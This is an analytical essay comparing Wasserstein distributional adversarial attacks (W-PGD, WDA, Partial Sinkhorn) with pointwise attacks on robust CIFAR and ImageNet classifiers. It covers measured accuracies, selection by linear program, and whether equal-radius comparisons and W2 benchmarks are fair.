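The share of the full W2 attack's advantage that the budgeted attack keeps also depends on how strong the pointwise attack is. Suppose the budgeted attack lowers accuracy by 7 points more than PGD does, and the full W2 attack by 14 points more, so the budgeted attack keeps half the advantage. If replacing PGD with AutoAttack lowers the pointwise score by 4 points, as it did for TRADES, the budgeted attack keeps only 3 of the remaining 10 points, or 30%. When the budgeted and full attacks leave nearly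 the same accuracy, the share barely changes with the pointwise score.

### The same networks with different scores

A more basic problem with the three-way comparison is that its scores differ from those in the 2025 paper's other table, even for the same network under the same attack, and the text doesn't identify the images used for the comparison.

The scores in the three-way comparison are too high for the usual test at 8/255. The Wang network, for example, keeps 90.64% accuracy under the pointwise attack. RobustBench distributes two networks under that label, and AutoAttack lowers their accuracy on test images to 67.31% and 70.69% at 8/255. Even at 2/255, Bai and colleagues measured only 88.40% and 89.72% with PGD in 2023. To explain the result, the comparison would have to use a radius below 2/255, or a weaker pointwise attack that leaves accuracy at 8/255 about 20 points or more higher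 than AutoAttack does.

The most likely explanation is that the three-way comparison used training images. Networks usually do better on images they have already seen. Bai and colleagues designed the budgeted attack for training, so they may have wanted to know how closely it imitates the full attack on training images. But this is an inference from the scores, and the paper doesn't confirm it.

If the accuracies were measured on training images, the comparison still tests whether the budgeted attack is a good substitute during training. It is weaker evidence of how the attacks would rank on new images, because training changes how far the training images are from the decision boundary. Many could be much farther from it than similar test images, which would change how much the attacker gains by moving allowance from one image to another.

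It would also complicate the contrast between the two kinds of network. A network trained without extra data learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, while those images are a small part of the training data for a network that also used 20 million synthetic images. The budgeted attack's different results might therefore reflect how closely each network has fitted these images, and the share it keeps on test images could be different for both.

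## Stronger W2 attacks from better search and selection

W-PGD sets how far to move each image while it is still searching for a change that makes the network misclassify it, so it uses part of the shared budget on images that are never misclassified. Le and colleagues' Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) first collects misclassified versions of as many images as it can, and only then selects which ones to use.

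### Finding candidates and shortening the change

WDA searches near each original for images that the network mislabels. A candidate found this way may lie well past the decision boundary, which uses more of the allowance than necessary. WDA therefore shortens the change by bisection, first testing the image halfway between the original and the candidate. If the network mislabels the halfway image, that image becomes the new candidate. Otherwise, WDA next tests the image halfway between that image and the candidate.

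Suppose a candidate differs from its original by 20/255, and the network starts to mislabel images along the line between them at 13/255. The search tests points at 10/255 (correct), 15/255 (mislabelled), 12.5/255 (correct), 13.75/255 (mislabelled) and so on. After 12 tests, the candidate is within 0.005/255 of the crossing point. With a W2 radius of 8/255, shortening the change from 20/255 to about 13/255 reduces its use of the average allowance per image from 6.25 times to 2.64 times.

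Bisection needs only the predicted label at each test, so it takes much less compute than more gradient steps. But it can't improve the direction of the change. If the image would cross the boundary at 9/255 in another direction, bisection still stops at 13/255. The distances WDA uses are therefore never smaller than the true distances to misclassification, so its measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true W2 accuracy.

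### Choosing candidates with a linear program

Let dᵢⱼ be the distance from image i to its candidate j, and let eᵢⱼ be 1 if the network mislabels the candidate and 0 if it doesn't. The candidates include the unaltered image, with a distance of 0. WDA then chooses a weight wᵢⱼ for every candidate:

maximise Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ, subject to Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1/N for each image i, Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼdᵢⱼ² ≤ δ² and wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For each image, only the closest misclassified candidate matters, so the program amounts to the knapsack rule with estimated distances instead of true ones.

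With three images and a radius of 8/255, the total allowance is 3 × 64 = 192 in units of (1/255)². Suppose the closest misclassified candidates for the three images are at 9/255, 10/255 and 12/255. Moving the first two images to their candidates uses 81 + 100 = 181. The third needs 144, so the remaining 11 is enough to move 8% of its weight, and accuracy is about 31%. If bisection brings the first candidate from 9/255 to 6/255, the remaining allowance rises to 56, which is enough to move 39% of the third image's weight, and accuracy falls to about 20%.

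WDA's ability to divide an image's weight among several candidates hardly matters for accuracy, although Le and colleagues stress it as a difference from earlier attacks, which return one altered version of each image. The linear program has N + 1 constraints, one for each image and one for the allowance, so it always has an optimal solution with at most N + 1 positive weights. Each of the N images needs at least one, so this solution splits at most one image, as in the knapsack problem. WDA's advantage therefore has to come from closer candidates and a better choice among them.

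### Results on 18 networks

The October 2026 version of the paper tests WDA on 18 networks from RobustBench: ten for CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet. The L-infinity ground norm measures the change to each image. The radius is 8/255 for the two CIFAR data sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The table gives percent accuracy for five of the CIFAR-10 networks. The pointwise column uses the minimum-margin attack (2022), which was the strongest pointwise search in these tests on the four robust networks shown.

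| Network | Clean | Pointwise | W-PGD | WDA, W-PGD candidates | WDA, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.82 | 58.72 | 46.35 | 42.57 |
| Cui, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.16 | 67.84 | 50.96 | 39.06 | 35.17 |
| Xu, WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69 | 65.84 | 52.38 | 41.55 | 40.76 |
| Sehwag, ResNet-18 | 84.59 | 56.01 | 46.71 | 31.42 | 25.19 |
| Undefended, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

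On the Cui network, W-PGD lowers accuracy by 16.9 points more than the pointwise attack does. The gap grows to 32.7 points for WDA with its own search, so the stronger attack nearly doubles the measured advantage of W2.

AutoAttack does slightly better than the minimum-margin attack on all four robust networks, by 0.1 to 0.5 points on three of them and about 2 points on the Xu network. These differences are small compared with the gaps between the pointwise and W2 columns.

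Results on the undefended network don't show which attack is stronger, because the pointwise attack already makes it misclassify every image. Of all the attacks and orders Le and colleagues tried on it, only two left any accuracy, at most 0.19%.

These results also provide an outside check on the earlier measurements. Le and colleagues at VinUniversity in Hanoi ran W-PGD on the larger of the two Wang networks and measured 55.57% accuracy. This is close to the 55.17% that Bai and colleagues at MIT, Imperial College London and Oxford had reported for the same attack and network.

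The new tests also measure the W2 advantage outside CIFAR-10, which Bai and colleagues had shown only in scatter plots. Accuracy under W-PGD was 13 to 15 points lower than under the minimum-margin attack on the four CIFAR-100 networks and 8 to 11 points lower on the four ImageNet networks.

### How much comes from the search and how much from the selection

WDA can take its candidates from any attack. Le and colleagues tried four existing attacks as well as their own search, which helps separate the value of selection from that of search. The table gives the mean W2 accuracy over the robust networks in each data set, calculated from the results for individual networks.

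| Attack | CIFAR-10 (9 networks) | CIFAR-100 (4 networks) | ImageNet (4 networks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-PGD without WDA | 50.6 | 23.2 | 35.1 |
| WDA, Auto-PGD with DLR | 48.2 | 23.1 | 30.7 |
| WDA, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 44.9 | 20.6 | 28.3 |
| WDA, minimum-margin | 41.0 | 13.5 | 24.5 |
| WDA, W-PGD | 37.4 | 14.2 | 25.1 |

Auto-PGD attacks each image separately and ignores the shared budget. Yet when WDA shortened its perturbations and selected among them, the cross-entropy version beat plain W-PGD on all 17 robust networks. An attacker can therefore ignore the budget during the search and still do better than an algorithm designed around it, if the selection afterwards is good.

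The WDA paper's new search lowered W2 accuracy further on every robust network, to a mean of 32.8% on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 14.52% under plain W-PGD, 8.14% with W-PGD candidates and 4.09% with the new search. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the figures were 15.26%, 8.29% and 2.65%.

Part of the drop from 50.96% to 39.06% on the Cui network comes from a wider search rather than from selection. W-PGD supplies the candidates in both cases, but an ordinary W-PGD run ends with misclassified versions of only 49% of the images, while WDA gets 61% misclassified. Selection can only choose among existing candidates, so WDA must have drawn on W-PGD images beyond the final set of one ordinary run.

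When the images share an allowance, bisection lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20 points, depending on the data set and on which attack supplied the candidates. Under a pointwise limit, it lowered mean accuracy by 1 to 2 points for W-PGD candidates and by at most 0.03 points for the others. The effect is smaller because a pointwise attacker gains nothing by shortening a change that is already within δ. Bisection still helps W-PGD because W-PGD moves some images past δ, and shortening brings a few of them back within δ.

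The new search is also faster than W-PGD on large networks. Le and colleagues report that it took 13 minutes on the Cui network, compared with 28 for W-PGD candidates, and 73 minutes on the Bartoldson network, compared with 197.

### What changed since February 2026

An earlier version of the paper, from February 2026, used a much cruder selection rule. Its basic WDA moved half of every image's weight to an altered version and left the rest on the original, which allowed larger changes, up to √2δ (about 11.3/255) under W2.

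This worked badly because half the weight stayed on unaltered images, so accuracy could never fall below half the clean accuracy. On the Cui network, the attack left accuracy at 72.61%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 67.73% under the narrower pointwise limit. The February paper presented the larger number of altered and unaltered images as a strength of the method, but here the extra images weakened the attack.

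A variant called WDA++ estimated each image's distance to misclassification and prioritized the closest images. It reduced the Cui network's accuracy to 39.18% under W2. The October version replaced both rules with the linear program and revised the search. On the seven CIFAR-10 networks in both versions, W2 accuracy is 2 to 5 points lower than under WDA++.

The October version also drops the February version's mathematical bounds on the worst-case loss of certain networks and its tests with an L2 ground norm, leaving only tests with the L-infinity ground norm. It adds two theorems about the choice of loss.

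### How much WDA probably still misses

The crude February attack's score is the average of the clean accuracy and the accuracy on the altered images, so we can also use it to calculate accuracy under a larger pointwise attack. For the Cui network under W2, accuracy on the altered images was 2 × 72.61 − 92.16 = 53.06%, at a radius of 11.3/255. Under W1, moving half the weight allows changes of up to 2δ, or 16/255. The score there was 60.01%, so accuracy on the altered images was only 27.86%.

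These figures cover distances beyond 8/255, where the rate for Carmon's network had to be assumed. Between 8/255 and 11.3/255, about 4.4% of the images become breakable for each additional 1/255, and between 11.3/255 and 16/255 about 5.4% do. The 4.6% assumed for Carmon's network therefore looks reasonable, although the two networks differ.

If distances are spread evenly within each interval, the W2 allowance at 8/255 divides as follows:

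| Distance to misclassification | Share of images | Share of W2 allowance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (already misclassified) | 7.8% | 0% |
| 0 to 8/255 | 24.4% | 8% |
| 8/255 to 11.3/255 | 14.7% | 22% |
| 11.3/255 to 16/255 | 25.2% | 74% |
| Above 16/255 | 27.9% | Not affordable |

The interval ending at 16/255 brings the total to 104% of the allowance, so an ideal attacker would run out just short of that radius and leave accuracy at about 29%. Accuracy was 35.17% under WDA, about 6 points higher, and 50.96% under W-PGD, about 22 points higher. The true W2 accuracy could be lower than 29%, since the February attack probably missed some breakable images at the larger radii.

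Part of the remaining gap comes from WDA's search, which is good at covering many images but doesn't always find the closest misclassified version. When Le and colleagues limited its candidates to 8/255, it left the Cui network at 70.09% accuracy, compared with 67.84% for the minimum-margin attack. On the Xu network the difference was 6.3 points. Pooling the candidates from both searches would be an easy improvement. The linear program doesn't have to use every candidate, so adding more can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

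### W1 attacks

A W1 attack limits the average size of the changes instead of their root-mean-square, so large changes use up less of the allowance than under W2. At the same radius, true accuracy under W1 can't be higher than under W2.

On the Sehwag ResNet-18, WDA with its own search left 25.19% accuracy under W2 and 12.89% under W1. Across the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, mean accuracy was 32.8% under W2 and 20.0% under W1, with gaps of 10 to 14 points. W2 attacks are the strongest of the three compared here, but W1 attacks are stronger at the same radius.

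The new search wasn't always the best under W1. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, it left 1.30% accuracy, while W-PGD candidates left 0.00%. When the allowance is large enough for nearly every image, the attack mainly needs a misclassified candidate for each, however distant the candidate is. W-PGD probably found candidates for a few images where the new search found none.

### When a higher worst-case loss doesn't mean lower accuracy

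WDA uses the network's errors to choose among candidates, while W-PGD is designed to raise the average loss. Le and colleagues prove that this difference can greatly affect comparisons of networks based on worst-case loss.

The result on cross-entropy counts any rule that turns an image into scores as a network. At every radius above zero, there are two such networks that cross-entropy ranks wrongly. One has perfect accuracy under attack and the other has almost none, yet the second has the lower worst-case cross-entropy. This holds for every Wasserstein order, including the pointwise case.

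A test set with a single image shows how this happens. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.501 everywhere, so it is always right by a narrow margin, and its cross-entropy is 0.691 whatever the attacker does. Network B gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at one point, where the probability is 0.4995 and a wrong class gets a higher one. If that point is 1.005δ from the image, a W2 attacker can put 99% of the image's weight there within its budget.

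| | Worst-case cross-entropy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.691 | 100% |
| Network B | 0.687 | 1% |

Network B has the lower cross-entropy because a narrow miss adds only slightly more loss than a narrow success, and its confidence on the remaining 1% of the weight reduces its loss further.

Another theorem in the paper identifies the losses that always rank networks correctly. Such a loss must have one value for every correct answer and a higher value for every wrong one, apart from a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy and DLR don't meet this condition because they vary with the network's confidence. ReDLR doesn't meet it either because it varies among correct answers.

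The networks in the proof are artificial. Network B is wrong at a single isolated point, which is unlikely for a real image classifier. Le and colleagues therefore also looked for reversals among trained CIFAR-10 networks, and found pairs that cross-entropy and classification error rank in opposite orders. Each comparison used a single image, chosen so that one of the two networks misclassified it, so these examples don't show how often reversals would occur over a whole test set.

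### Partial Sinkhorn

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2026) addresses the same conflict between loss and errors differently. Its attack maximises the average loss within a W1 allowance, with a penalty that discourages large changes to images the classifier already mislabels.

They first tried it on 1,000 artificial points in two dimensions, with a straight line separating two classes. Without the penalty, the attack pushed points that were already on the wrong side farther from the line, while with the penalty it moved points near the line just across it. The penalty thus has a similar effect to ReDLR in W-PGD.

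Bertolace and colleagues then used Partial Sinkhorn to attack linear classifiers that distinguish the handwritten digits 0 from 1 and 3 from 8. They compared it only with FGSM, the one-step pointwise attack. For the same total change in pixel values, Partial Sinkhorn reduced accuracy more than FGSM when the changes were small and by about the same amount when they were large.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing an allowance among images. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, which is the best choice under an L-infinity limit but inefficient when the measure is the sum of all pixel changes. An attack that concentrated on the few pixels with the largest weights would beat FGSM on this measure even if it gave every image the same allowance.

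The results also provide little evidence about W2 attacks on robust deep networks. Bertolace and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks, and they plot accuracy as curves without reporting a score at a fixed L-infinity radius. Their convergence proof requires the loss to be a convex function of the image, which holds for a linear classifier with the usual losses but generally not for a deep network.

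## Whether comparing attacks at equal radius is fair

Every attack that meets the L-infinity limit also meets the W2 limit at the same radius, so an ideal W2 attacker can never do worse than an ideal L-infinity one. One objection to the measurements above is therefore that the lower scores under W2 may be little more than a consequence of the definitions.

### How much the definitions settle

An ideal pointwise attacker with a radius of 8/255 breaks every image that a change of up to 8/255 can break. An ideal W2 attacker can therefore break more images only because it is allowed to change some images by more than 8/255.

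At equal radius, the attack with the looser definition is always stronger. This is why W1 attacks beat W2 attacks, but that alone does not justify testing networks with W1.

The objection is right about the direction of the difference, but its size depends on the network, not just the definitions. The measured gaps at 8/255 ranged from 6.1 to 21.9 points.

In practice, W-PGD isn't guaranteed to be stronger than a pointwise attack at the same radius. On the L-infinity networks, it did worse than AutoAttack unless it used ReDLR. The budgeted attack has no such guarantee even in ideal form, so its lead over pointwise PGD is an empirical result.

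### Matching the attacks in other ways

At equal radius, both attackers have the same root-mean-square limit. A tester could instead hold another quantity equal, such as the largest change to any image.

If each image may change by at most 8/255, the W2 limit is redundant and the two threat models are the same. In Le and colleagues' results, WDA with W-PGD candidates left the Cui network at 39.06% accuracy under the W2 limit, but at 72.24% when each image was capped at 8/255. The minimum-margin attack was stronger than the capped WDA by 4.4 points, leaving 67.84%.

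A looser cap restores much of the advantage. On the same network, breaking every image that can be broken within 11.3/255 uses about 30% of the W2 allowance and leaves at most 53% accuracy. The W2 allowance only limits the attacker once the cap reaches nearly 16/255. Below that, an ideal W2 attacker does the same damage as a pointwise attacker whose radius equals the cap.

Another option is to hold the damage equal and compare the radii. W-PGD left Carmon's network at 66.59% accuracy at 4/255 and 46.32% at 8/255. A straight line between these scores reaches AutoAttack's 59.53% at about 5.4/255. The same calculation for the other networks tabulated earlier, from the scores that Bai and colleagues list, gives:

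| Network | Pointwise accuracy at 8/255 | W2 radius at which W-PGD matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen 2020 | 51.56 | 4.0/255 |
| Wang 2023 | 70.69 | 4.7/255 |
| Carmon 2019 | 59.53 | 5.4/255 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 5.4/255 |
| Gowal 2021 | 66.11 | 6.1/255 |
| Andriushchenko 2020 | 43.93 | 6.6/255 |

By the earlier estimate, an ideal W2 attacker on Carmon's network would need a radius of only about 2.7/255 to break exactly the images that the pointwise attacker breaks at 8/255, and it would change none of them by more than 8/255. Comparing attacks at the radii where they do equal damage therefore avoids the objection about larger changes. It also measures how much of the allowance a uniform limit wastes. The ideal W2 attacker needs about 12% of the total squared change that limit allows, and W-PGD needs about 45%.

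On the Cui network, a W2 attack at 8/255 lowers accuracy roughly as much as a pointwise attack at 12/255 to 15/255. The February version of the WDA paper implies pointwise accuracies for this network of 53.06% at 11.3/255 and 27.86% at 16/255. Interpolating between these gives a matching pointwise radius of about 11.7/255 for W-PGD and about 14.6/255 for WDA. A stronger pointwise attack would reach the same accuracies at smaller radii.

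### Networks that tie under the pointwise attack

W2 scores are not redundant, because they don't always rank networks as pointwise scores do. Two networks tested by Bai and colleagues nearly tie under AutoAttack at 8/255 but differ by 13 points under W-PGD. One is a ResNet-18 that RobustBench labels Addepalli 2021, and the other is the Chen 2020 network with the largest gap between its pointwise and W2 scores.

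The last two columns estimate what an ideal W2 attacker would leave, using the same assumptions about distances as for Carmon's network.

| Radius | Addepalli, pointwise | Chen, pointwise | Addepalli, W-PGD | Chen, W-PGD | Addepalli, ideal W2 | Chen, ideal W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 73.85 | 79.68 | 68.54 | 67.45 | 56 | 60 |
| 4/255 | 66.70 | 71.61 | 58.76 | 51.23 | 40 | 42 |
| 8/255 | 51.06 | 51.56 | 42.91 | 29.66 | 16 | 13 |

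Part of the difference at 8/255 probably comes from how far the images are from being misclassified. Chen's network starts with higher accuracy but loses it faster, dropping 20.1 points between 4/255 and 8/255 compared with 15.6 for Addepalli's. If both trends continue, more of the images that Chen's network still classifies correctly at 8/255 will fail at slightly larger perturbations, which a W2 attacker can use. This accounts for only about 3 of the 13 points.

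Results at the smaller radii suggest that much of the rest comes from the attack algorithm. At 2/255, an ideal W2 attacker moves no image as far as 7/255 on either network, so the estimate doesn't depend on guesses about distances beyond 8/255. Chen's network is 4 points more accurate than Addepalli's by this estimate, but 1 point less accurate under W-PGD. At 4/255, W-PGD left the accuracy of Addepalli's network at least 7.7 points higher than a W2 attacker could have, while the same check found no such gap for Chen's.

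This could be wrong in two ways. The pointwise scores at 2/255 and 4/255 come from PGD, which may have missed more images on Chen's network than on Addepalli's. Chen's network may also have unusually many images whose smallest successful perturbation is just over 8/255, which would make more of the 13-point difference real.

Better attacks can reverse the ranking of two networks. Under plain W-PGD, Sehwag's ResNet-18 is 2.5 points more accurate than a similar network from Rebuffi. Under WDA with its own search, Sehwag's network is 0.8 points less accurate than Rebuffi's.

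The Xu and Wang WideResNet-28-10 networks give better evidence that W2 scores can reflect real differences between networks. Xu's network is 3.4 points less accurate than Wang's under AutoAttack at 8/255. The two are almost equally accurate under plain W-PGD, at 52.38% and 52.34%, but Xu's is more accurate by about 2 to 6 points under all five versions of WDA that Le and colleagues tried.

The implied pointwise accuracies at larger radii fit this result. Xu's network has 54.3% accuracy at 11.3/255 and 32.8% at 16/255, compared with 52.9% and 29.5% for Wang's. So Xu's network seems to fail on more images at radii below 8/255 but also to classify more images correctly under much larger changes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the February attack that produced these figures worked less well on Xu's network. At 8/255 it left that network's accuracy 2.5 points higher than AutoAttack did,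 compared with 0.3 points higher for Wang's.

Pointwise accuracy at every radius gives the full distribution of distances to misclassification, so even an exact W2 score would add no information. A benchmark could publish pointwise accuracy at 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, and readers could see at which of these radii two networks differ. Compressing this information into one W2 score is convenient, but it makes a poor search for adversarial examples harder to spot.

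### Who could carry out a W2 attack

Bai and colleagues assume that the W2 attacker knows both the network and the data distribution perfectly. Many attackers have a narrower aim. Someone who wants to get one particular picture past a content filter gains nothing from using less of the perturbation budget on other pictures.

An attacker who wants many errors can use a sample of images to estimate the best attack's cutoff distance, then handle new images one at a time. The root-mean-square change will stay close to the limit as long as the new images resemble the sample.

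A pointwise limit is easy to justify because it aims to keep every altered image recognisable. It is harder to explain why a real attacker would face a limit on the average alteration. An average limit might suit a defender who monitors the total alteration in a large collection, but it gives little protection against one badly altered image.

### Larger changes and human eyes

Under the distances assumed for Carmon's network, an ideal W2 attacker would change about 30% of the images by less than 8/255, change about 37% by between 8/255 and 16/255, and leave the rest unchanged. It would change most images less than a pointwise attack that always uses its full radius of 8/255, but a large minority more.

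Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, study changes of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They argue that networks should resist visible changes too, because real attackers aren't confined to tiny ones. But some changes of this size alter the label a person would give the image, and the network shouldn't keep the old label then. Their training method tries to make the network agree with a human judge instead of always enforcing the original label.

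Attacks at radius 8/255 already make some images harder for people to label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a small test on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that its best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

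The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The other invalid images did not clearly show an object of the correct class.

If people correctly labelled all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. That assumption is generous. The three participants were also team members, a small and unrepresentative group, and they mislabelled some of the original images, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that every image stays recognisable at 8/255.

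Neither Bai and colleagues nor Le and colleagues report a similar human test of W2 images. AutoAttack left the network from the human study at 73.71% accuracy, and WDA left it at 42.57%. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the AutoAttack figure to 79.49%, which gives a rough idea of how much invalid images could matter.

If the same share, about 28%, of the images that WDA broke were invalid, removing them would raise the W2 figure to about 51% and shrink the gap only from 31 points to 29. The true share is probably above 28%, since WDA can make larger changes, but it would have to be about 81% to eliminate the gap.

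### Distribution shift and unseen images

Distributionally robust optimisation gives another justification for the W2 limit, one that doesn't depend on a human attacker. The limit covers every nearby collection of images, however the difference arose. Bai and colleagues connect this with Knightian uncertainty, an economics term for uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to.

They also derive a guarantee for unseen images. If the training and test sets both lie within ε of the full population, they lie within 2ε of each other. Accuracy on the test set is then at least as high as the worst accuracy that a Wasserstein attacker with radius 2ε could cause on the training set. Bai and colleagues combine this with their first-order estimate of that worst accuracy. The probability that the distance condition fails is at most

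2K exp(−K εⁿ min(M, N))

where N and M are the numbers of training and test images, n is the number of pixel values and K is a constant that depends on n and the Wasserstein order.

Order 2 suits this kind of argument better than order ∞ because a few rare images unlike anything in the training set have little effect on the W2 distance between sample and population, but can entirely determine the W∞ distance.

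For CIFAR-10, however, the guarantee is again useless in practice because n, the number of pixel values, is so large. With ε = 8/255, εⁿ is about 10⁻⁴⁶¹⁹, so unless K is extremely large, no achievable number of images would noticeably reduce the bound. Bai and colleagues mention another researcher's result that avoids this dependence on n under stronger assumptions. They leave testing their own guarantees to future work.

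A W2 radius of 8/255 is also small compared with ordinary variation between photographs. Two different pictures of cats nearly always differ by far more than 8/255 in at least one pixel value, so a newly collected test set would usually lie well outside the limit. The attacker also chooses the most damaging changes within the limit, whereas changes caused by a new camera or different weather aren't chosen to do damage. We therefore can't tell from a network's W2 accuracy whether it will cope with a natural shift.

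### What a benchmark should measure

In February 2026, Le and colleagues concluded from their W2 and W1 results that standard benchmarks "significantly overestimate true robustness against distributional shifts". In the October version, they don't make this claim in the abstract or conclusion, and argue instead that attacks should target classification errors directly.

The February claim confuses accuracy under a pointwise limit with accuracy under a W2 limit. RobustBench uses a pointwise limit by design, with the norm and radius stated. A network can have 73.71% accuracy under that limit and 42.57% under a W2 limit without either figure being wrong. Showing that RobustBench overestimates accuracy under its pointwise limit would require a better pointwise attack.

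The February paper also tried that, by building its search into an existing ensemble, Adaptive Auto Attack. On the seven CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity limit, the combination lowered accuracy only 0.04 to 0.17 points further than AutoAttack did. On the four ImageNet networks it lowered accuracy 0.2 to 2.6 points further, but the existing ensemble achieved nearly all of that without the new search. By the benchmark's own definition, its CIFAR-10 scores for these networks were close to the best anyone could measure.

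The criticism makes more sense as a criticism of how people read the scores. Someone who takes 73.71% as a general measure of resistance to small changes may not realise how many of the images that survive at 8/255 are misclassified at a slightly larger radius.

The human study suggests the opposite problem, that pointwise benchmarks make networks look worse than they are. Its researchers predict that even with unlimited computing power, accuracy under AutoAttack will level off near 90%, which is about their estimate of human accuracy. They propose removing invalid images from the test and designing attacks that preserve the correct label. A W2 limit doesn't prevent invalid images, because it restricts the size of the changes, not what the altered images show.
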